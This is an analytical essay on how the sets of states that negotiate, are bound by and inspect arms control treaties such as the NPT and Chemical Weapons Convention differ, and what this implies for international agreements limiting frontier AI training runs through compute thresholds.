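# Who Negotiates, Who Is Bound and Who Inspects: Changing Membership Across the Stages of Arms Control and AI Agreements

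## What does it mean for a treaty's membership to change from stage to stage?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, has 193 member states, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Nearly every state in the world has therefore agreed to destroy any chemical weapons it owns while international inspectors verify the work, but only a few ever had any.

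An arms control treaty is an agreement between states to limit weapons or the activities that could produce them. The states that write the rules, the states that would have behaved differently without them, and those who check compliance can be groups of very different sizes. Reference works usually give a treaty's membership as a single number, which doesn't show who belongs to each group. Whether the groups should differ is now a practical question for artificial intelligence, because a few countries train the most capable AI systems and nearly all countries would be affected by the results.

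### Three stages

We can split an agreement into three stages and ask who belongs to each. In the *decision stage*, participants negotiate the agreement's norms and rules and hold any later votes to change them. The *scope stage* settles which states' activities the agreement limits. In the *implementation stage*, participants carry out the agreement. The most important part of this stage is *verification*, which is any process the parties use to judge each other's compliance.

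This division into stages is a tool for analysis that treaty law doesn't use, and the stages can overlap or recur. Negotiators often settle the scope in the same weeks they write the rules, and a vote to amend the treaty twenty years later is a return to the decision stage.

Textbooks tend to use a longer sequence. *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), lists agenda setting, policy formulation, decision making, implementation and evaluation. It has no separate stage for deciding whom the policy covers. This hardly matters for a national law, which applies to everyone on the territory, but it matters here because a treaty applies only to the states that accept it.

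*Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025) offers a closer parallel. Bennett interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts, examined ten arms control treaties, and divides treaty-making into three phases: initiation; negotiation and production; and adoption, dissemination and verification. The last phase combines joining and checking, which suits a study of how treaties come about but blurs the difference between a state that accepts a limit and a state that inspects.

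Bennett's interviews also suggest that the decision stage is narrower than its formal membership. Small groups do most of the negotiating, and the chairperson often picks their members. Delegations with little money or technical staff struggle to take part, so a treaty that 150 states adopt may have had only a dozen real authors. According to Bennett, the number of states still matters a great deal when a treaty works by making a weapon taboo, because the taboo needs support from as many states as possible to look legitimate.

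### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The basic rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States never ratified the convention, but the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) quotes the State Department's position that many of the convention's provisions are customary law, which binds states through general practice. American officials therefore treat much of the convention as binding.

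States first negotiate a treaty's text and then adopt it. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule (Article 9). A state can be outvoted at this stage, and it can also help write a treaty that it never joins.

Signature usually comes next. If the treaty requires ratification, signing doesn't yet establish a state's consent to the obligations, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material. Signing shows only that the state is willing to continue the process, though the state must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state gives its consent by *ratification*. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at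 home and pass any laws the treaty needs. A state that didn't sign can join by *accession*, which has the same legal effect as ratification, if the treaty allows it or all the parties agree.

*Entry into force* is a separate step, when the treaty begins to bind the states that have consented to it. The treaty normally sets the condition for this, such as a given number of ratifications. If it sets none and the negotiating states agree on none, then under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention the treaty enters into force only once all of them have consented, so any one of them can block it by delaying consent.

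What about a state that stays out? Under Article 34 a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The next two articles treat burdens and benefits differently. An obligation arises for an outsider only if the parties intend it and the outsider expressly accepts it in writing; for a right, the law presumes the outsider's assent until something shows the contrary. Article 38 leaves one other route, by which a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders as custom. Custom grows out of what states do over time, though, and the drafters of a treaty can't schedule it. Nor can they extract consent by threatening an invasion, since Article 52 makes void any treaty that a state concluded under the unlawful threat or use of force. (Trade pressure is outside the words of that article.)

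Five states can't impose a limit on a sixth by voting for it. They can persuade it, pay it or make staying outside the treaty unpleasant, but the sixth state is bound only if it agrees.

The law is more flexible within a treaty. Article 17 lets a state accept only part of a treaty if the treaty permits this or the other contracting states agree. Article 41 lets some of the parties change the rules among themselves if the treaty doesn't forbid it, the other parties' rights and duties stay the same, and the change doesn't undermine the treaty's purpose. A more common way to get different memberships is the framework convention, a broad treaty that sets general duties and leaves the specifics to later protocols, which states join separately. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a version of this for AI, with wide scope and specific obligations on the issues where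 states already converge.

### Formal and effective scope

Suppose 150 states ban a machine that only five of them could build. The ban's *formal scope* is the 150 states it legally binds. Its *effective scope* is the five states whose behaviour it changes, because the others could not have broken the ban anyway.

Their promises still have some value. A state that can't build the machine today may be able to in ten years, and by then it will probably demand more in return for its consent. Membership also gives legal standing. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows any party, including any of the 145, to suspend the treaty with respect to itself if another party commits a breach so serious that it "radically changes the position of every party".

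Formal scope can be looked up in the ratification records, but effective scope has to be estimated, and people will disagree about which states to include. They may disagree about a state that has the money and the engineers to build the machine but has never tried, or one that could build it if a neighbour sold it the parts. The chemical weapons case shows how easy it is to guess wrong. Few states owned stockpiles, but many have chemical industries that could make the agents, so the ban on production constrains far more states than the duty to destroy stockpiles does. This is also why inspectors may visit any member to look for banned production. The group in the opening example is small only because it is limited to states that had stockpiles to destroy.

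### Two meanings of narrower verification

A proposal that "fewer states" take part in verification can mean that inspectors visit fewer states or that fewer states do the inspecting. These are separate choices with different risks. If inspectors visit only some members, the rest could acquire a forbidden capability undetected. Limiting which members inspect means the others have to rely on the inspecting states' findings.

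Inspectors visited only the few owners of chemical stockpiles to check their destruction, but many states have a role in the inspections. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose member states elect its 41-member Executive Council. The New START treaty, which capped the long-range nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia from 2011, had only those two parties, and they inspected each other. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, many states are inspected, but the states with recognised nuclear arsenals mostly are not. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, as Wasil and colleagues point out. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while a party to it, until defectors exposed the work.

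When an agency carries out inspections, it is harder to say who the inspecting states are. All the members own the agency in a sense, but they don't all have the same influence over it. At the IAEA, inspection findings go to a 35-seat Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects states to the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. A member without a seat is formally one of the inspecting states but has no part in the Board's judgment of the evidence.

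States can also monitor one another without an inspection agency or an invitation. They use *national technical means*, which are satellites and other monitoring systems that a state runs without the other side's help. The parties to START I, a forerunner of New START, relied on these for most of their monitoring and promised not to interfere with one another's satellites. Even a state outside a treaty can inspect this way if it can afford the satellites.

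### Training runs and compute thresholds

In most proposals to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, the regulated activity is the *training run*, the computation that produces an AI model. A large number of chips process data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The total is roughly

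chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed reached in practice × seconds.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An owner of 1,000 such chips would need 1,000 days for the same run.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation above which an agreement requires states to report a training run, open it to inspection or forbid it. Under the MAGIC ("Multinational AGI Consortium") plan, one of the stricter proposals CeSIA describes, member states would make cloud companies block any run above a set size on their territory, and a single international facility would do the advanced work.

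The choice of threshold strongly influences which states a rule affects in practice. A very high threshold affects only states with the largest clusters of chips. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once guessed, in a remark that CeSIA quotes, that "maybe five" clusters in the world would fall above an extremely high threshold and so have to admit inspectors. That guess is several years old and the count has surely changed, but lowering the threshold tenfold would still make the rule affect more states, although it would bind the same members as before.

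An agreement's effective scope can also change while its text stays the same. CeSIA warns that the link between computation and capability may weaken as algorithms become more efficient. In the invented example, suppose developers learn to get the same model from a tenth of the computation. The run then shrinks to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the owner of 1,000 chips can finish in 100 days. More states can now do what the agreement was meant to stop while staying below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

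To lower the threshold, the parties have to go back to the decision stage. Under the default rule in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, every contracting state may take part in negotiating an amendment, but the amendment binds only those that accept it. Each revision could therefore leave two groups of members with different thresholds. A treaty can set a different amendment rule, and one whose threshold becomes outdated this quickly would need to do so.

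### The possible combinations

The table below covers the case where few states have mastered the technology, so the effective scope is small in every row. The small group of states may differ from one column to the next.

| Design | States that decide | Formal scope | Effective scope | Inspected states | Inspecting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same members throughout | few | few | few | few | few |
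| General ban, general inspection | many | many | few | many | many, through an agency |
| General ban, inspection of capable states | many | many | few | few | many, through an agency |
| General ban, capable states inspect one another | many | many | few | few | few |
| General norms, limits for capable states only | many | few | few | few | few or many |
| Rules by a few, open to all | few | many | few | few or many | few or many |
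| General ban, no inspection | many | many | few | none | none |

A treaty's membership can grow from one stage to the next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty in which the United States and China lead a wider coalition and are the first members of its governing council, so the group that makes decisions starts out smaller than the group bound by the limits.

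An agreement between those two states alone would belong in the first row, where the problem lies with countries outside the agreement. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), asks whether a US-Chinese pause would need capital controls to keep American investors from funding chip factories, data centres or AI laboratories in other countries. A country with no large cluster today might have one soon if money and engineers moved there. Under Article 34, the two parties could restrain their own investors but could not forbid the host country to build.

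## Does adding members weaken an agreement?

If a pause between the United States and China could fail because other countries carry on, the obvious remedy is to bring those countries in. The usual objection is that each reluctant state that joins will want weaker rules, so an agreement can have many members or demanding terms but not both. Political scientists call this the trade-off between *breadth*, the number of members, and *depth*, how far the agreement moves them from what they would have done anyway. A treaty that asks 190 states to carry on as before, for example, is broad but has no depth.

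The best-known version of the objection comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, three political scientists writing in 1998. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with eleven states that pollute a shared body of water. The states range from most to least willing to cut pollution, and the members of the agreement vote on a single limit. Under majority rule, the limit is the one the middle member prefers. If all eleven states belong, that member is the sixth most willing state. If only the five most willing belong, it is the third, and the limit is much stricter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assumed a two-thirds majority, but the reasoning is the same. They advised starting with the committed states and admitting the others as they become more willing.

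On this account, reluctant states weaken an agreement by voting in the decision stage. A state that joins after the founders have settled the text accepts the limit as it stands. A small founding group can therefore add members later without letting them shape the original rules, although the new members may still get a vote on amendments.

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, whose 2001 article began the study of "rational design", explained the features of international institutions, including membership, as negotiated answers to particular problems. They didn't treat size as good or bad in itself. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, summarises their expectations that membership should be restricted where members are strongly tempted to cheat and wide where they mainly disagree over who gains and who pays. Verdier disagrees with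 the second expectation, for reasons discussed below.

### Three states and two rules

Suppose three states could each cut some harmful activity, and State A would accept a cut of 10 units, State B 6 and State C only 2.

If a treaty requires the same cut from every member and every member must consent, the most reluctant member determines the size of the cut. A and B on their own would each cut 6, for a total of 12. If C joins, all three cut 2, and the total falls to 6. If the treaty instead lets each state set its own cut, A and B together cut 16, and adding C raises the total to 18.

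Gilligan's main reply to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom is that the trade-off comes from assuming all members must adopt the same policy. C wants to keep its own pollution high but gains nothing if A pollutes more, so there is no reason to relax A's limit for C's sake.

Gilligan supports this with a formal model of bargaining. Each state *i* chooses a level of pollution *x*, has a level *z* that it would choose if left alone, and would like everyone else to emit nothing. Its welfare is

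U<sub>i</sub> = −(x<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>i</sub>)² − the sum of x<sub>j</sub>² over all other states j.

A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that lists the members and sets a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, the treaty fails for that round and a new proposer is chosen at random. The proposer therefore has to offer each state at least as much as that state could expect from refusing and waiting. The proposer also has to make complying more attractive than cheating, given that all the members return to their old levels for a time after a breach.

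In Gilligan's worked example, four states would each emit 1 unit if left alone and a fifth, a heavy polluter, would emit 2. Without a treaty the total is 6. A treaty among all five brings the heavy polluter down to 1.34, the proposer to 0.51 and the other three to 0.11 each, for a total of about 2.2. If only the four lighter polluters make a treaty, the heavy polluter still emits 2, the three non-proposers come down only to 0.33 each, and the total is about 3.5. The three cut more when the heavy polluter joins because its cut makes the treaty more valuable to them, so the proposer can ask for more in return. Gilligan proves more generally that adding a member never weakens the other members' commitments, except possibly the proposer's.

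In the example, the burden of a broad treaty also falls more heavily on the three lighter polluters. They give up almost nine tenths of their emissions, while the heavy polluter gives up a third, because they suffer most without a treaty and so will accept worse terms.

Gilligan's historical examples fit the argument fairly well. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the market economies of the time, and he finds no sign that the founders worried about breadth. He adds, however, that he hasn't modelled trade, where members can deny the benefits to outsiders. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals came into force in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, and each had its own permitted level. The trade-off did appear in plans for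 Europe's monetary union, which needed one policy for everybody because it would have a single money supply. Its planners argued at length about letting a "hard core" of states go first.

Arms control is often closer to the monetary union. States can negotiate different ceilings on missiles, but a ban has only one level, zero. A compute threshold above which nobody may train a model would also be a single policy. Negotiators could still vary deadlines, payments or inspections, but they couldn't soften the ban for a reluctant state without giving it an exemption.

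Even a uniform rule gets weaker only if some member objects to it. In the earlier example of a ban on a machine that five states could build, the other 145 have little reason to ask for a weaker ban, unless they hope to build the machine one day or want something in return for their votes. The total number of members is therefore a poor predictor of how weak a proposed treaty will be, and it is more useful to count the states that would find the rule burdensome.

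### When separate commitments stop adding up

The total of 18 depends on each state making its offer independently. In practice, a government often looks at what the others are doing before deciding what to accept. The table changes the illustration in three ways.

| What the states will accept | Total cut with A and B only | Total cut with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| The same cut for every member | 12 | 6 |
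| Separate cuts | 16 | 18 |
| Separate cuts, but A will cut at most three times as much as any fellow member | 16 | 14 |
| Separate cuts, but A will cut at most 5 units more than its rival, C | 11 | 15 |
| Separate cuts, but C, if left outside, expands by half of what A and B cut | 8 | 18 |

When A's cut depends on what its fellow members do, the trade-off returns. A's parliament might tolerate a treaty without C but refuse to ratify one that lets C in on easy terms. A then cuts 6 units instead of 10, and C's cut of 2 doesn't make up for the 4 units lost.

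Rivalry works differently, because if A measures its security against C, A worries about C whether or not C has signed. A can't safely cut 10 while C cuts only 2, so the total falls short of 18. But the total would be lower still if C stayed out, and C's small contribution adds 4 units because it also lets A cut more. Arms control is closer to this case than to Gilligan's lake, because the number of missiles a state wants usually depends on how many its rival has. In his model, the pollution level a state prefers doesn't depend on what others emit.

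Outsiders can also undo what members achieve. Factories may move to C when A and B tighten their rules, or C may buy the materials they no longer use. Gilligan notes that states might pollute more when others pollute less under a different welfare function, and says he chose his function partly for simplicity. In the last row of the table, C's membership is worth 10 units, only 2 of which come from its own cut. A narrow agreement looks worst in this case, and C is in a strong position to demand payment for joining.

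C may also prefer to stay out and benefit from the others' agreement. The heavy polluter in Gilligan's example does, scoring −0.55 outside the four-state treaty and −0.74 inside the five-state treaty. It joins only because the model lets a single refusal block the whole treaty. Gilligan admits that this is a limitation, since real treaties usually come into force without every relevant state. He has shown that a reluctant state's membership needn't weaken what the others promise, but getting such a state to join is a separate problem.

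Separate commitments also require the negotiators to know what each state would accept. State A would cut 10 units, but if it claims that 6 is its limit and the others believe it, the agreement loses 4 units of cuts. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that this is a reason to return to uniform terms. When the organisers can't tell which states are exaggerating, individual bargaining encourages every state to claim hardship. Under a single offer, a state gains nothing by exaggerating because it can only join or stay out.

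### Treaties with side deals

Diplomats can also combine the two approaches by writing one text for everybody and adding arrangements for the difficult cases. Verdier studied how this worked in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

His model begins with two neighbouring rivals, where *z* is the strength of their rivalry and *c* is the cost of a nuclear programme. If neither arms, both score 0. If only one arms, it gains *z* − *c* and its neighbour loses *z*. If both arm, neither gains an advantage and each loses *c*. When *z* is larger than *c*, each is better off arming whatever the other does, so both arm and end up worse off than if neither had.

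The nuclear powers, which Verdier treats as a single actor, can offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. A state that intends to keep its promise will join if

a + d ≥ z − c.

If a programme costs 3, a state whose rivalry measures 5 needs incentives worth 2, and one whose rivalry measures 12 needs incentives worth 9. A treaty generous enough for the second state would give the first more than it needs. Verdier therefore expects three groups, and he finds them in the history of the NPT. Some states, such as Mexico and Senegal, joined on the treaty's own terms. Others needed a private arrangement. South Korea, for instance, gave up a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs after the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor project and promised to keep its forces in the country. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined,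 because the nuclear powers were unwilling to offer them enough. Because a severe conflict over who bears the burden led to exclusion in this case, Verdier rejects the expectation that such conflict leads to wide membership.

Verdier also reports a statistical link between the burden of compliance for a country, the incentives it received and its decision to join. This gives his argument some support, though he describes the model as custom-made for this one treaty.

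Thompson and Verdier turned the idea into a general theory. They assume that a small group of founders wants to enlist other states. A uniform treaty has to offer everyone enough to attract the member that demands the most, so the rest receive an excess, which they call the *member surplus*. Individual deals avoid this surplus but take more work to negotiate and supervise. If each of a hundred states had to bargain with every other, they would need 4,950 negotiations.

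In an invented example, four states would join for payments of 1, 2, 3 and 10 units, and each agreement costs 5 units to negotiate and run. One treaty that pays everyone 10 costs 45 in all. Four individual deals cost 36. A treaty that pays everyone 3, with a side deal that pays the fourth state another 7, costs 29. Including the fourth state accounts for 15 of those units, made up of 3 from the treaty, 7 from the side deal and 5 to negotiate and run the side deal. The founders should leave it out if its membership is worth less than 15 to them.

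Thompson and Verdier therefore predict that states will use a multilateral treaty where negotiation takes a lot of effort and the surplus is small, as in human rights. Where negotiation takes little effort and the surplus is large, they expect bilateral deals, as in foreign investment, which has more than 2,700 separate treaties. When both the effort and the surplus are large, states should mix the two forms and exclude more states than in the other two cases. The uniform part of a mixed regime will probably be shallow, because it is easier to get deep commitments from the states that find compliance hardest by dealing with them one at a time.

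The paper's examples of mixed regimes are trade and climate. In the climate talks, many states accepted the general framework, but only 38 took on binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Binding only some members could have been a sensible design, but the limits did not cover the two largest emitters, China and the United States.

The four cases illustrate the theory but are a weak test of it. The authors themselves judged whether costs were high or low in each field, and they concede that transaction costs are notoriously difficult to measure. Trade fits only partly, because the theory predicts a good deal of exclusion, but more than three quarters of the world's states had joined by the end of the Uruguay Round in 1994.

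Thompson and Verdier leave open why founders would want members that contribute nothing. Keeping them out lets members discriminate against them, which may give them a reason to join and contribute. Admitting them anyway exposes them to majority votes and pressure from the other members. The choice probably depends on whether members have anything to withhold from outsiders.

### How much an inspection gives away

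Verification raises a separate problem from the limits discussed so far, because an inspection good enough to catch cheating may also expose a state's weaknesses. Moheb (2021), in *21st Century Trust Issues*, an undergraduate thesis on arms control, describes a general dilemma in which more verification makes every member's arms programme more transparent and every member more vulnerable to the others. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring which reveals too much can prevent a deal.

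Verdier's payoffs help to show how that could happen. A state that cheats gains z − c. If inspectors catch it, it loses the reward for membership and suffers a penalty. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

chance of detection × (reward + penalty) ≥ gain from cheating.

If the gain from cheating is 2 and the reward and penalty together are worth 8, inspectors need to catch at least one cheat in four. Suppose they can do this only by learning the location of half a country's missile bases, but a rival who knew the location of a third could destroy the force in a surprise attack. Then no inspection plan will satisfy both sides, even if both want the limit. A heavier penalty could make a deal possible, because a lower chance of detection would be enough and inspectors would need less access.

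The risk of exposing secrets is a stronger reason to limit the number of inspecting states than the number of inspected ones. Every additional government that sees the findings might use them or pass them on, so the inspected state has to plan for the recipient it fears most. Adding another inspected state mainly exposes that state's own secrets. An agency can reduce this risk by reporting only whether a country is within its limit, but the other members then have to trust the agency's judgment without seeing the evidence, and some may refuse.

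Moheb counted the verification methods in agreements from 1925 to 2010. The number of parties on its own gave contradictory results, but among multilateral agreements, those with more parties tended to have more methods. Perhaps states want more checks when they have to rely on many partners they don't know well. The count doesn't measure how intrusive the methods were or who carried them out, so even in a large treaty with many methods, only a few states might inspect.

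### What studies of past treaties can show

Researchers have also looked for the breadth-depth trade-off in collections of real agreements, where part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the supposed dilemma too simple and probably misleading, because depth has several dimensions. For example, states may respond differently to very specific duties than to strong enforcement. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade regime, separates the depth that members promise on paper from the depth visible in their behaviour.

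The effect of adding members may also depend on timing. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off is present when a group of states first makes a trade agreement, since a large group starts with very different preferences, but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. This gives some support to starting small, though trade partners can exclude outsiders from the benefits, which members of an arms treaty mostly can't do.

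There is little quantitative work on arms control itself. The political scientist Sarah Kreps assembled a dataset of 48 agreements proposed since 1945 and studied how their legal form affected their entry into force. According to *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong, 2021), a master's thesis that uses the same data, Kreps found that agreements that build on earlier ones are more likely to become binding.

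Budlong asked which agreements last. She took the 29 that had entered into force and called an agreement long-lived if it survived for more than 24 years. She recorded whether each one had a body for settling disputes, any verification, at least one nuclear-armed member, and a provision for transferring technology. She then used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of these yes-or-no features that go with long life.

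She found that agreements with a nuclear-armed member tended to last longer, as did those with a body to handle disputes and, more surprisingly, those without verification. Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no verification. One was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary arrangement among exporters of nuclear technology, which was 46 years old when she wrote.

States ask for inspections when the stakes are high and they don't trust each other, and such agreements would be fragile with or without inspectors. An agreement that requires little of its members needs no inspection and gives nobody a reason to leave. Both effects would produce Budlong's pattern even if verification made every treaty that had it last longer, so the pattern doesn't show that inspections make treaties fail. Budlong says her method can't establish that a lack of verification makes agreements last.

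The sample also leaves out the 19 agreements that never entered into force. The dataset doesn't include talks that collapsed before producing a text, so it can't be used to tell whether disagreement over inspections ended some of them. Most of the cases that didn't fit Budlong's pattern were less than 24 years old and had not had time to qualify. Twenty-three of the 29 agreements had a nuclear-armed member, so nearly any large group of treaties picked from the list would share that feature.

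Survival is also a poor measure of success. The Biological Weapons Convention survived while the Soviet Union was secretly breaking it. Andrew Reddie's 2019 dissertation, as Budlong reports it, examined compliance instead and found no significant difference between bilateral and multilateral agreements. Treaties without verification had a substantial risk of non-compliance, and so did those with the most intrusive inspections. Budlong suggests that the ideal level of verification may lie somewhere in between. The same selection problem could also explain the risk under the most intrusive inspections, since states may insist on them for partners they already expect to cheat.

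*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a theoretical paper, predicts that narrow agreements will be deep and long-lived while broad ones will be shallow and short-lived. Budlong's data can't test this for arms control because she recorded whether a nuclear-armed state belonged, not how many states belonged. Moheb counted the parties, but only once for each agreement. Neither thesis separates the states that wrote the rules from those that had something to give up or those that inspected. A treaty with 150 signatories and five inspected states would have the same party count in Moheb's data as one with 150 of each.

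## Which arms control treaties had many members but narrower limits or inspections?

The fullest example is the NPT, which two governments largely wrote and nearly every state has joined.

### A committee of eighteen and two drafters

The negotiations formally took place in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union created it by bilateral agreement in 1961, according to *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a declassified official history from the U.S. Department of State. Five seats went to NATO states, five to Warsaw Pact states and eight to nonaligned countries, including India, Mexico and Sweden. France never took up its seat because President de Gaulle considered the committee a propaganda exercise. China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, belonged neither to the committee nor to the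 United Nations. Two of the five states that the treaty would recognise as nuclear powers therefore took no part in the committee's negotiations.

The American and Soviet representatives chaired the committee together. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that they met privately, agreed on a text and then each presented the same draft. The draft of 24 August 1967 left Article III, on inspections, blank.

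The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to treat Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Its six members (Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) already had their own nuclear inspectors and saw no need for the IAEA's. The Soviet Union distrusted inspections run by a group of NATO members, and one Soviet diplomat complained that the Euratom countries wanted "special treatment" so they could evade the IAEA. In November 1967 the Americans proposed that states could make their agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group. The Soviet Union accepted this in January 1968, and the co-chairs presented a complete text the same month.

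Other governments did change the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mexico was the first to propose the article on nuclear disarmament that became Article VI. Italy and West Germany objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and the United States agreed to an initial term of 25 years. In the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's record of the debate on the new draft, one delegate noted with satisfaction that the text had grown from eight articles to eleven, largely through proposals made in the committee.

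West Germany had no seat on the committee, but few countries had more influence. American officials told the West German government that they had consulted no other ally as extensively. William Foster, who led the American arms control agency, worried that the treaty would be "acceptable to the FRG [West Germany] and no one else". The ability to build a bomb seems to have given a government more say than a seat on the committee did.

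The committee never endorsed the treaty. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the committee's Soviet co-chair held that it couldn't endorse the treaty without unanimity, but saw no obstacle to the co-chairs taking it to the UN General Assembly themselves. After further changes to the treaty, 95 states voted on 12 June 1968 to commend it. France, Argentina and Brazil abstained.

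For that vote, American officials planned to isolate the "near-nuclear" states, such as India, from the overwhelming majority of countries with "no prospect of developing nuclear weapons". They were counting on states outside the treaty's effective scope to give it legitimacy, and trying to stop states inside that scope from persuading the others not to support it.

### Whom the treaty binds and whom it inspects

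UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify. These five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states make them. All other members promise not to acquire them. Every member agrees to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

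Article III requires the non-nuclear members to accept *safeguards*, the IAEA's accounting and inspection of nuclear material, on everything in their civilian programmes. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but the article forbids all members, including them, to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards will cover the material.

West German officials feared that inspectors would learn industrial secrets while American and British competitors faced no inspections. In March 1967, to make mandatory inspections easier to accept, the United States proposed that Britain join it in volunteering civilian plants for IAEA inspection. All five nuclear-weapon states now have such *voluntary offer agreements*, under which the state lists the facilities it is willing to open and the IAEA chooses among them. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR,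 still explains these agreements in *Voluntary Offer Agreement* as a way to calm fears of commercial disadvantage.

The IAEA chooses very few facilities. A table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, lists ten across all five countries for 2024. A Hiroshima for Peace list for 2022 also has ten: three each in France and Britain, two in China, and one each in Russia and the United States. By comparison, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 checks at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations worldwide in 2025, according to Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language report on the IAEA's annual statement.

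More visits to the five nuclear-weapon states would reveal little about whether they comply with the NPT. The treaty allows them to have nuclear weapons, so a state among the five that moved civilian uranium into a warhead would not break the ban on acquiring them. The voluntary offers spread some of the burden of inspection but were never a way to catch cheating. Members have also put off applying the same checks to everyone. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) point out in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* that the NPT's review conferences of 2000 and 2010 called for universal safeguards only after the complete elimination of nuclear weapons.

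The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022) counts all but four nations as members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the end of 2025, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, and three non-nuclear members still had none. But many of the 182 have no reactor or enrichment plant. States with little or no nuclear activity can sign a simplified protocol that exempts them from most routine safeguards procedures, and in 2025 eleven of them still used an old version so limited that the IAEA could reach no conclusion about them. Inspections therefore give other members important information about far fewer than 182 states.

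### Who judges the evidence and who can change the rules

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Caughley's survey for the UN's disarmament research institute, divides verification into monitoring what states do, analysing the evidence, and determining whether a breach has occurred. Under the NPT, the IAEA's staff monitor and analyse, and its 35-member Board of Governors makes the formal finding.

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, each outgoing Board fills thirteen reserved seats by designating the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among those ten. In practice, this keeps the five nuclear-weapon states on the Board year after year. They help judge other countries under a system in which they are barely inspected themselves, which is one source of the complaint that the NPT discriminates.

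The Statute also dates from 1956, twelve years before the NPT, so a state can sit on the Board without belonging to the treaty. India has never joined the NPT, but in September 2005 it voted with the majority when the Board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. The reserved seats thus let a state outside the treaty take part in implementing it.

Board members also have power over the decision stage. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that is on the Board when the proposal circulates. The same states must then ratify it for it to take effect, and it binds only the states that ratify. With about 190 parties, an amendment needs nearly a hundred votes, and any one of about 35 governments can block it.

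The states closest to having a bomb had pressed for protection on this point. Japan's ambassador called an early version of the amendment rule "unequal, discriminatory", and West Germany didn't want a majority of other countries to impose new duties on it. In March 1967 the United States offered the rule from the Outer Space Treaty, under which amendments bind only the states that accept them. The final text keeps that protection and adds the vetoes.

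The parties have never amended the treaty, even when its inspections plainly failed. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had been running a secret weapons programme. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that safeguards had concentrated on declared material and facilities, so a state could hide a programme by not declaring it. The IAEA's Board responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

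This avoided Article VIII but left each state free to choose whether to sign. By the end of 2025, 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force. Non-nuclear states urged the United States to accept the same terms, and it did so with an exclusion for national security, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an analysis of the American protocol.

### The NPT's record

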